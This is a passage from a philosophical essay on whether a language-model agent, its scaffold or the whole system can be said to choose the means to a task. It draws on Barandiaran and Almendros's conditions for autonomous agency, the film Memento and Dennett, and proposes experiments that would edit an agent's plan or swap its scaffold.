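That concern is serious for an agent that has to keep promises for months, but less serious for one fixing a single bug, because the agent only has to last as long as the task. Within one run, a log can record which call wrote "correct the loop" and what was in the context at the time. Randomness doesn't rule out choice either, since a person who might take a different route to work on another day has still chosen today's. RL could make an agent more consistent from run to run, but a trained model still keeps no record of earlier calls unless something outside it stores one.

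### Does choosing the means require ends of one's own?

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, set a much higher standard for agency. Their example of an agent is a bacterium, which produces its own components and the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Because it has to maintain itself, sugar is good for it and some other chemicals are bad. When it swims towards sugar, it acts on norms that come from its own way of existing.

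Their three conditions for autonomous agency come from a 2009 paper that Barandiaran co-wrote, which reviewed existing definitions of agency and identified what they have in common. The system has to produce or sustain itself, its norms have to arise from that process, and it has to be the source of its interactions with the environment. They conclude that a language model fails the first two because people maintain it and its measures of success come from training objectives that people chose. It partly meets the third, especially inside an agent, because its earlier output helps determine what it does next.

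Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his wife's killer. Clark uses the same film to argue that such notes can be part of what a person knows. The two uses are compatible. Leonard's notes help him continue a search that already matters to him, whereas Barandiaran and Almendros say that nothing matters to the model in that way. A to-do list can help a model keep track of a repair without making the outcome matter to it.

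On this view, neither the model nor the scaffold chooses the means in the full sense, and neither does the whole system. But choosing a means may not require an end of one's own. It's informative to say that a chess program chose to sacrifice its queen to force checkmate, even if winning means nothing to the program. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models are hard to exclude on theories that treat thinking as information processing. Their conditions are better suited to judging whether an agent's ends are its own than to identifying which part found the means.

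RL doesn't change Barandiaran and Almendros's verdict, because they count its rewards as norms from outside. But it may weaken one of their supporting claims, that language models never realise they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them to look. In the DeReAct baseline, Claude Opus 4.5 usually tested its work although the prompt didn't tell it to. They could reply that both the habit of testing and the standard it serves came from training. Their conclusion would then depend on where the standard came from, not on whether the model can catch its own errors.

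### Which disagreements could experiments settle?

Suppose two researchers have complete logs of the export repair and can rerun it with any change they like. They could edit the plan to see whether the agent follows it, clear the context to see what survives, or move the model to another scaffold to see whether it still reproduces the bug first.

The results would settle several of the disagreements above. If the agent ignored every edit to its plan, it would be hard to argue that the stored text works like Otto's notebook or meets Fodor's requirement for a plan. If the model made the same choices in every scaffold, an observer could predict them from the model alone. The researchers could also check whether code or the model ended each run, which would show how well the Cartesian account describes that agent. They might still be unable to give each part a percentage of the credit, for the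 reason Lewontin gave about causes that work together.

Two people could agree on all these results and still disagree about who chose the means, for example because only one of them thinks a chooser must have needs of its own. They might also disagree about whether a plan enforced by code is a commitment, or whether two sessions with the same weights are one agent. More runs would not help answer these questions, because each depends on how we decide to use a word.

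The same distinction applies to training. An experiment could show that RL had moved the decision to stop from the scaffold to the model. To say whether the model now chooses to stop or has only learned a habit its developers rewarded, we must also decide whether a choice has to be subject to the chooser's own standards. Barandiaran and Almendros think it does, while Dennett's approach requires only that we can predict what the system will do by treating it as a chooser.
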